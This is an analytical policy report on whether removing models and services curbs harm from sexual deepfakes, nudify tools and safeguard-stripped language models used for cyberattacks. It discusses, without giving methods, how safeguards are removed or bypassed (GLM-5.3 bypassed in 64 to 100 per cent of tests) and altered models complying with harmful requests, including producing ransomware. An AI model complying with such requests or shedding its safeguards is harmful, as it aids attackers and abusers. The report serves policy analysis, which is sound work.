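Most laws on sexual deepfakes punish people who make or share the images. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, makes publishing them a crime and requires websites to remove them on request, but does not cover people who supply the models. The British government went further on child abuse imagery in February 2025, when it announced an offence of possessing, creating or distributing an AI tool designed to generate such imagery. It included the offence, which carries a prison sentence of up to five years, in the Crime and Policing Bill.

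An offence of this kind removes the need to argue, as Gorwa and Veale did, that a model could count as an image because someone can convert it into one. It also covers possession, so anyone who downloaded a model before a repository deleted it would break the law by keeping it. Police still have to find the file, which they will usually do only after seizing a computer for some other reason.

Proving what a tool was designed for is harder. A model trained on abuse images is a clear case, but a general image model that can produce such images without having been built to do so is not. An adapter for a young-looking celebrity is also unclear when its owner combines it with a separate pornographic model, because neither file was necessarily designed to depict abuse.

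Repositories already treat models made for child abuse imagery more strictly than other models. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them and removing between five and ten a month, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic children. Yet Wang and colleagues classified 1,105 of the models in their eight-site survey as advertising sexual content involving minors. These findings may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues did not limit their category to realistic images and counted copies on different sites separately. They also relied on an AI classifier that got about 12 per cent of its labels wrong in a test.

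Britain has passed a ban on supplying the tools for making sexual images of adults, but it was not yet in force in June 2026, according to Transformer. That month, the European Parliament approved a broader measure, which Bouchaud and Semenzin describe as banning AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. It was due to apply from 2 December 2026 if the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, formally adopted it. The safeguards provision would avoid the problem of proving intent and could apply to many of the Spaces in the audit. It is less clear that it would apply to an adapter on a repository, since the ban concerns AI systems and an adapter does nothing until someone combines it with a model.

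The threat of prosecution might deter archivists, who are mostly volunteers with little to gain from the risk, but the 4chan users studied by Medeiros and colleagues were not very worried about the 2025 laws. One asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests, and another replied that it had not. Some had moved to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, partly because they believed the law did not apply there.

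## Does removing language models without safeguards keep them from attackers?

Someone who wants help breaking into computers can choose from thousands of language models, whereas an adapter is useful because it depicts one particular person. Developers train most of these language models to refuse such requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can cheaply remove those safeguards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cautions that people who run a model themselves can get around even robust safeguards. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Attackers probably lost very little, because close equivalents stayed on the site.

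### How many altered models there are

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unrestricted" or "jailbreak". On 9 September 2025, 1,303 accounts had 8,608 matching repositories, which made up less than 0.5% of the models on the site. The number of new ones each month grew fastest in the second half of 2024, with jumps after companies released major new models. Growth then slowed, probably because fewer notable models came out for people to alter.

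These repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting about a tenth of them, for which there are no figures. By comparison, a single ordinary model, a small version of Qwen, had 38.4 million. As with all Hugging Face download counts, the number of people could be far smaller than the number of downloads. Many of those people probably have no interest in attacks, since the search terms included "roleplay", which would pick up models used for interactive fiction.

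Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. However, complying with a request doesn't mean that a model can carry it out well. The most common size in the collection was about 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop, and a model that size may write ransomware badly.

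*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. This count is lower than the 2025 one, but that does not mean the number of such models fell, because the 2025 search used a much wider set of words.

In the 2025 data, the top five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent of the downloads and the top 20 supplied 85.8 per cent, so Hugging Face could remove the most popular altered models by acting against a handful of users. But this might not cause a lasting shortage. The largest account, with 1,593 repositories, seems to belong to one person, and several other big suppliers are individuals who routinely convert models into convenient formats. Others could take over that work. One of the best-known suppliers had already become less active by 2025, and the collection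 kept growing.

### The removal in October 2026

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's safeguards does not in itself break that rule, because the person who removed them may have had another purpose. The policy therefore relies on the maker's intent, which Gorwa and Veale considered the easiest standard to assess and to evade.

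The model that Hugging Face took down was a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. It was labelled in its title as a model for offensive cyber use. In November the same uploader still offered another altered version of GLM-5.3 under nearly the same title, without the words about offensive use. The uploader reported that this version refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

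If Hugging Face removed the model because of the wording of its title, it should have removed others too. Stokel-Walker found several models whose makers openly marketed them for attacks. The makers of one, a GLM-5.3 derivative, said they had tested it by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. It may have acted on a complaint, as it did with some of the adapters for sexual images.

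The word "offensive" is also a poor guide to criminal intent. Companies pay security specialists, known as red teams, to attack their systems and report what they find. A model made for that job can do the same things as one made for criminals. GitHub had the same difficulty in 2021 with code that exploited Microsoft's email server.

There are no published download figures for the deleted model, so it is unclear how many people had already obtained it or how many later downloaded the uploader's other version.

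### What GLM-5.3 can do

Most altered models are too weak to matter much to a serious attacker, but GLM-5.3 is capable enough to matter. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

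*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. In one test, the models tried to build a complete exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, for known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a harder test on 100 tasks from other software, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored zero on the harder test.

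An Anthropic researcher also left GLM-5.3 working on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

All the targets were isolated from real systems, and a 12 per cent success rate on known bugs does not mean that 12 per cent of real attacks would work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But a US government assessment earlier in September also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Z.ai was worried enough to delay releasing the weights.

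Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests without any change to the weights, which weakens the case for removing altered copies. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed complied with every harmful request. An attacker who can no longer find an altered copy can therefore download the original and get most of the same help. Removing altered copies would matter more for a model whose own safeguards were hard to defeat.

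### What real attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in its assessment of the period to 2027 that only the most capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations. The agency considered it almost certain that most other groups would focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models.

For most of 2026 there was little public sign of a surge in attacks. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning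 open models.

On 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September. Attackers were using software that directs a language model through the steps of a break-in, much of it written for red teams, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these programs was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

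This is the best available evidence that real attackers use open models, but it leaves out most of the information needed to judge a repository's controls. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. Martin does not mention any particular model, or whether the attackers' models had lost their safeguards. The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, around the end of August, but the attack software was spreading at the same time.

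Lambert's observation is also less reassuring than it seems, because investigators may never learn which models attackers run on their own machines.

### Resold access to closed models

An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on a company's servers. Illegal resellers sell this access without the company's approval. The buyer gets a stronger model than any open one and does not need a powerful computer.

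The NCSC mentioned open models and resold access as alternatives, which suggests that at least some attackers can use either. If so, removing open models would push some of them towards resellers. How many would move depends partly on price, and no figures seem to be available for what resellers charge. Open models have been cheaper than official access to closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled.

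Resold access to a closed model is less useful to attackers than a downloaded model. The closed model normally keeps its safeguards, and the company that runs it can look for suspicious requests and close the account. The company may see only the reseller's details, and the reseller can open another account, but each closure interrupts every buyer who depended on it. Moving attackers from downloaded models to resold access could therefore reduce harm even if just as many people attempted attacks. This is an inference from how the services work, and nobody has measured the effect.

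### Unskilled attackers and capable ones

People who want Hugging Face to remove more of these models are mostly worried about attackers with little skill. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that this is very different from offering the results to everybody, and called the site's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned that anyone, whatever their intentions, can now use capabilities close to the best available.

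Many booter customers who could no longer pay through PayPal, their usual method, did not switch to Bitcoin, which gives this argument some support. Similar people might abandon an attack if they had to alter a model first.

Delay also gives companies time to fix flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders before attackers had comparable models, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That head start is getting shorter. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

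Opponents of removing these models reply that it would affect the wrong people, because a capable attacker can alter a model in private, while a researcher or a small security team may rely on a ready-made one. Defenders need models that will write an exploit when asked, to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, and Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can help them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says that an altered model is just "an answering machine" and that people will not necessarily misuse it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain why models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

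The two sides agree about experts, so they disagree only about how much harm comes from people who can run an altered model but can't make one. That group may be small for the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which would take up about 160 gigabytes at half a byte each, more than a laptop can hold in memory. Someone who can set it up on rented servers and connect it to attack software could probably also find an altered copy outside Hugging Face or alter the original.

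The attacks that the NCSC described also spread the effort of getting a model over many targets. The NCSC said that the new tools were fast, persistent and cheap, and that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. If removal added an hour to the search for a model, and the attacker then used it on 1,000 organisations, the delay would be 3.6 seconds per target. A curious teenager who wants to attack one school might well give up after that hour, but a criminal group would not.

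Beginners can also use a hosted model without safeguards, which is easier than downloading one. In October 2025 Sokhansanj checked a large marketplace for hosted inference and found only one uncensored model among 529. By September 2026, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026), at least one company was selling subscriptions to hosted models without safeguards and promoting them to red teams. Deleting files from Hugging Face doesn't affect a service that already has its own copies, but police could close the service, as they have closed booters.

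### What a gate can record

Gating might seem to satisfy both sides, because researchers could still get a model after identifying themselves. The second altered GLM-5.3 already has a kind of gate, since users must accept conditions before they can access its files.

The contact details that such a gate collects could help investigators trace a careless downloader. But the details go to the uploader, and someone who advertises unrestricted models has little reason to turn people away. A criminal can also give a throwaway address and claim to be a researcher.

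A gate also cannot record what happens after the download, such as whether the user tested a company's defences or broke in, who received copies, or how many people sent requests to a server running the model. Sokhansanj points out that people who re-upload a model need not require a login, even if the original did. To keep reliable records, a repository would have to gate every copy, including the unaltered original when its safeguards are as weak as GLM-5.3's.

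Z.ai briefly restricted access to GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners test it for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone pass them on. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Those models stay on the companies' own servers, so the companies can check what registered customers do as well as who they claim to be.

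## Have app-store removals and site closures reduced sexual deepfakes?

Apple and Google have removed many apps that undress people in photographs, and authorities have closed some of the websites that do the same or host the results. No one has yet measured a lasting fall in the number of sexual deepfakes made. After the best-known hosting site closed in 2025, posting rose on three other sites, though it is unclear how much of the rise the closure caused. The sharpest fall in requests came after X restricted its chatbot Grok, which runs on servers that its developer controls.

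### How an open model becomes a nudify service

A nudify tool is an app, website or bot that turns a clothed photograph of a real person into a sexual image. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that most run on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The operator hosts the model, so the customer only has to upload a photograph and does not need an adapter trained on images of the person. Services usually give away a few images, then charge 10 to 50 US cents each.

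Operators already have their own copy of the model, so a repository cannot stop them from using it by taking it down. But they still need search engines, app stores or social media to bring in customers, payment companies to collect money, and hosting companies to keep the site online.

ISD surveyed 181 nudify sites in March 2026 and examined 28 of them closely. Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites and shields them from attack, served 104 of the 181, and the hosting company Vercel served 28. Those two companies could therefore interrupt most of the sites at once, although ISD warns that operators could quickly switch providers. ISD also found at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to share an operator, so when one site closes, its customers may find the same business at another address.

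Operators get around the payment companies in several ways. Some sites have a "pay by card" button that converts the payment into cryptocurrency behind the scenes. One site with over a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited people to take payments for it through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Revolut. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple or Google. Apple and Google could therefore still process some of the industry's payments even if they removed every nudify app from their stores.

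These methods may keep more customers than booters did when they switched to Bitcoin, because customers press an ordinary card button and do not have to learn anything new.

### How many people visit the sites

ISD estimates that the 181 sites it studied had an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In an earlier study, Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites, which reportedly had about 18.5 million visitors a month. The research company Graphika had counted over 24 million visitors to 34 providers' sites in one month of 2023. Three other estimates cover only ten leading sites each.

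| Period | Sites counted | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million visitors |
| 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million visitors |
| October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | About 54 million visits |
| October 2026 | 10 | Over 38 million visits |

These figures are not reliable evidence of a trend, even though the audience appears to shrink and then double across the first three rows. Each study searched for sites in its own way and counted a different number of them. ISD included face-swapping tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, so some of the visitors it counted may not have wanted sexual images. A person who used three sites would probably count as three visitors. ISD's figures are also modelled estimates from SimilarWeb, a web analytics company,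 rather than direct counts.

The last two rows are also easy to misread, because their estimates of traffic to the ten leading sites come from different research teams, whose lists of the top ten may have little in common. The apparent fall of nearly 30 per cent in 2026, the year in which app stores removed nudify apps and prosecutors seized websites, may therefore partly or wholly reflect the different lists.

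Following the same sites over time gives a fairer comparison. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that visits to ten leading nudify sites were 4 per cent higher in October 2025 than six months earlier. Traffic to some individual sites changed more than the total, with visits to the main address of one notorious site more than doubling. A fixed list also misses new sites, so it could understate growth.

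### What closing the referral routes could remove

ISD also estimated how people reached the ten most popular sites in its survey. The table covers December 2025 to February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
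| Display advertising | 4.4 | 2.7% |

If social media companies and advertising networks had blocked every link to these sites, they would have stopped at most 10.2 million of the 161 million visits, or 6.3 per cent. YouTube sent more visitors than any other social platform, accounting for 1.8 million visits, or 1.1 per cent of the total.

The long-run effect could be larger, because many people who arrive directly must have discovered the sites some other way. Suppose all direct visitors first arrived through the other routes, in the proportions shown in the table. Blocking social media and display advertising, which supplied 13.3 per cent of the visits that were not direct, would then eventually remove 13.3 per cent of all visits. If half of the people affected found the sites by another route, the reduction would be less than 7 per cent. The reduction could be higher if analytics services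 count links opened in private messages as direct visits, or if people who arrive through advertisements return unusually often.

Search engines and linking websites supplied 41 per cent of visits, so restrictions there could achieve much more. ISD found links to nudify tools on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo, often in articles listing the "best" ones. Some of these were on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Removing such pages would mostly affect newcomers, as closing the booter section on HackForums did.

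Websites that link to nudify tools may be harder to discourage, because the tools' operators pay them for referring customers. One nudify site claimed to have paid $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40 per cent of the revenue from each referral.

People can still reach nudify tools through smaller routes such as advertising. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for these tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta prohibits them. Mantzarlis found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that Meta was still carrying advertisements for the platform behind one of the leading sites.

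### What the app stores removed

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group that investigates technology companies, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million. Both companies deleted most of them. ISD still found many nudify apps when it searched both stores in March, but the same searches returned none in June.

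These searches measured only the availability of apps that used the expected words. A developer can rename a nudify app as a photo editor, and ISD notes that people also misuse face-swapping and clothes-changing apps made for other purposes. The 705 million downloads are also a poor measure of abuse, because an app that can undress someone may have millions of users who never use it for that.

It is not known whether fewer people used nudify tools after the removals. An iPhone owner who can no longer find an app can open a nudify website within seconds or use a bot on Telegram. ISD found at least 36 nudify bots there, and some of their descriptions listed where users could go if Telegram removed the bots.

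Still, the removals could have put some people off. An unfamiliar website that asks for a card number looks riskier than an app in an official store, where a teenager may be able to pay through an existing account. Casual users should be the most likely to give up.

Researchers could test whether people moved from apps to websites, even if Apple and Google removed the apps everywhere at once. They could compare countries where the apps had been popular with countries where few people used them, much as Alpert and colleagues compared American states by earlier OxyContin misuse. If people did move, visits to nudify sites should have risen more in the countries where the apps had been popular. No such study seems to have been published.

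### MrDeepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing sexual deepfakes a crime. A week later MrDeepfakes announced that it was closing because a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. The provider may have been reacting to the vote, but nobody has confirmed this.

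In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) treated the vote and the closure as a single shock because the two events came so close together. They studied three sites that stayed open: a 4chan board for sexual image requests and two large pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. They collected posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the shock.

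The synthetic control for each site combines its other pornographic sections. These sections should share the site's general changes in activity, but a law against deepfakes gives their users little reason to post more or less. The table shows how much the average number of weekly posts after the shock differed from the synthetic control.

| Section | Difference in weekly posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
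| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes and other fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The ranks compare each section's gap with those of the comparison sections, relative to how closely each had matched its synthetic control beforehand. A section could easily rank first of 10 by chance, but is much less likely to rank first of 51 that way. The largest rise, on 4chan, therefore has the weakest statistical support of the three that ranked first.

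As a share of each section's average weekly posts over the whole study, the three main rises were roughly a third on 4chan, half on Website A and an eighth in Website B's "AI-generated" section. Website A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, and the "AI-generated" section gained 11 more. "Newly active" meant not having posted for two months, so some of these contributors were returning users.

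The 4chan figure of 3,294 counts all extra posts on the board, including replies, rather than extra deepfakes. The average thread had about 12 posts, so the rise is equivalent to about 280 extra threads a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts and judged that 86.1 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

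#### Did the shock cause the rise?

On Website A, posts began to exceed the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest, or reacted to a British deadline of 16 March for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. When the researchers moved the start of the shock back to mid-March, the average gap was slightly larger, at 763 posts a week. This confirms that posting rose, but the cause is unclear. MrDeepfakes was still open in March, so its users had no obvious reason to leave then.

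The estimate for 4chan is less trustworthy because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and the site returned only three days before the vote. The outage also affected the comparison boards, so the synthetic control should allow for some of the disruption. But people with unanswered requests may have come back faster than people who browse other boards. Still, the rise lasted longer than one would expect from a backlog of requests alone.

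On Website B, posts in the "AI-generated" section fell slightly until mid-June and then rose steeply. Users choose their own labels, and some may have stopped tagging posts "Celebrities" once the law made that riskier. The fall of 65 posts in the "Celebrities" section could be chance, but if it was real, relabelling could explain part of the rise of 103 posts elsewhere. Pictures labelled "AI-generated" also don't necessarily show real people.

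A more general objection is that image and video models were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posting in the AI sections even without a new law or closure. The synthetic controls could not have allowed for this, because the comparison sections mostly contained ordinary pornography. Civitai also banned models of real people in May, which may have led some of its users to ask for help on 4chan.

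#### What happened to the total?

The study measured only the sites that might have gained users and did not subtract what disappeared when MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts over the site's seven-year lifetime, or roughly 134 a week. The increase on Website A alone was more than five times that weekly average.

If posts on the two sites are comparable, total posting rose. Former MrDeepfakes users probably don't account for most of the increase, unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the time it closed or they posted much more after moving. The study did not track individual accounts between the sites, so its term "redistribution" is a guess about where the extra posts came from.

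They also measured posts rather than views. Only registered users can open Website A's deepfake section, so a video there may reach fewer people than it would have on MrDeepfakes. The audience for deepfakes could therefore have shrunk even as posts increased.

The study is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not reduce posting on these three sites over the next five months, but weak evidence that they caused people to post more. It could not test the Act's requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours, which did not take effect until May 2026.

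### X's limits on Grok

At the end of 2025, many people on X began replying to women's photographs with public requests for Grok to undress the women. xAI, Grok's developer, runs it on servers xAI controls, so the company could change what every user could do simultaneously. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people.

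ISD searched for public posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January. About 33,000 were posted in February and 15,000 in March. Grok seemed to have stopped producing the images by then, so most of the later requests probably failed. Many of the earlier images were still on X in late March.

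The limits probably stopped far more images than removing a downloadable model would have. They may not have caused the whole fall in requests, though. The surge had coincided with the peak of media attention and was already over by 11 January, three days before xAI added the safeguards. Some people had presumably joined in because others were doing it, and would have lost interest anyway. On 6 February, Britain also made it an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to create one. ISD's search covered only public posts, so it missed private requests to Grok.

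There seems to be no direct evidence on whether people whose requests Grok refused went elsewhere. Alternatives would have been easy to find on X, where 3,674 accounts posted links to one nudify tool more than 7,000 times between November and April. X sent 1.3 million visits to the ten leading nudify sites from December to February, but ISD published only the three-month total, not the monthly figures that would show whether visits rose after 14 January.

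Some of Grok's users may not have wanted a substitute. ISD argues that people who made these requests in public often wanted the woman to see the result and be humiliated by it. A nudify site produces a private file, which the user then has to post under their own account. Cornish and Clarke's theory would predict less displacement among users who wanted Grok to humiliate someone in public than among those who only wanted the picture.

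### Lawsuits and seized domains

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 and later added others. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that after 18 months the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. The city expected to win by default against at least three more, who had not defended the case. Chiu said 11 of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

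That qualification matters because an operator can block visitors from one state and still serve everyone else. Eleven sites is also a small number compared with the 181 that ISD found. Some of the eleven may have been important, but there are no figures on where their users went. The ten sites that Indicator tracked had slightly more visits in October 2025, more than a year after the lawsuit began.

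In June 2026 the US Justice Department also seized two websites that hosted finished deepfakes, CFake.com and SOCFake.com. They were the first domains it had seized under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accused of helping to run CFake. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators had found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with some 4 million views a month.

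Three months later Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 domains that sold deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to his office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). The case began with a complaint from one woman. Lane's *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged nobody and that Bragg acknowledged many more such sites were operating.

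Closing a hosting site can help the people shown in its images even if its users move elsewhere, because someone has to upload each image again before strangers can find it. Closure does much less to prevent new images, since anyone who had been making deepfakes for CFake could keep making them with the same tools. No published study examines how posting or traffic on other sites changed after either set of seizures.

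Traces of a closed site can also remain in search results. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, they found results from domains that had been removed, for example through seizure. The images were gone, but a politician's name could still appear beside the name of a deepfake site. They recommend that search engines delete all results for a domain once authorities seize it. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which put links to nudify tools next to a politician's portrait or biography. Removing existing deepfakes would not affect those pages.

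### The EU ban

The European Union adopted its ban on nudify tools in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban covers supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

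General image generators are exempt if they have adequate technical safeguards. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who alters an open-weight model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the altered system. This spares the original developer from liability for every later change, but authorities have to find whoever made the change, who may be anonymous or outside Europe.

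On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudification began, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites in Germany and Italy. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Indicator had also tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph, to avoid using a real person's picture. None rejected the photograph because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

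The sites' main precaution was to ask users to confirm, usually by ticking a box, that they had consent. That is very unlikely to count as an adequate safeguard. But the test could not prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the photograph did not exist. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators inspect how the sites process photographs, or test the sites with pictures that real people have donated.

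One day is too short to judge the law, and not all the authorities responsible for enforcing it were ready. National regulators share enforcement with the EU's AI Office. Germany gave the job to its telecoms regulator, which reportedly received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. Austria had not yet named an authority, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a statement from the country's Green party. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines explaining what the ban covers.

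Britain's experience with a related rule suggests that many operators will not comply voluntarily. Since July 2025, sites that carry pornography have had to verify that British visitors are adults. Of the 163 nudify sites that ISD could reach from Britain in April 2026, only two did so.

The Commission may have more success with large companies, because they have far more to lose in Europe than an anonymous operator registered in Belize. On the first day, acting under a separate law that lets it fine major platforms, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify tools off their services.

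Even perfect enforcement inside the EU would leave most of the industry's customers unaffected. The ten leading sites had over 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, and 6.3 million of them came from the EU. Blocking all of those EU visits would cut the sites' traffic by about a sixth, or by less if some Europeans used VPNs. Traffic would fall further only if the operators closed altogether or the companies they depend on stopped serving them worldwide.

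## Can a government restrict an entire open model by restricting its hosts?

In 2026, American officials debated restricting whole families of Chinese open-weight models, regardless of use. As of early December, no general federal rule stopped American companies from downloading or hosting these models. Limits on American hosts could probably drive many businesses away from the models, but would do much less to stop attackers, who can keep a copy they already have or rent a server abroad.

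### What Washington considered after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Moonshot denied it, and Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect on K3.

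Some officials had wanted restrictions for at least a year. The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules in summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Kimi K3 revived the idea, and senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They backed off after technology companies objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

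| Measure | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trade blacklisting of DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms | Approved by a panel of agencies, then held back |
| Order making American hosts liable for breaches involving Chinese models | Considered, not issued |
| Ban on American cloud companies dealing with the developers | Shelved |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal government systems | Pending in a House bill |
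| Ban on Chinese models and their derivatives in the Defense Department | Pending in the Senate's defence bill |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Official warning about distillation | Issued in September |
| Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips | Adopted in November |

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back the blacklisting to avoid friction with Beijing. The disclosure plan would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, as a way to discourage use without new restrictions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The White House agreed a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but it is voluntary and explicitly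 does not cover open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

Neither of the two measures that went ahead restricts hosts. In their September warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models and recommend ways to limit the damage. The chip rule concerns the computing power that Chinese developers can rent.

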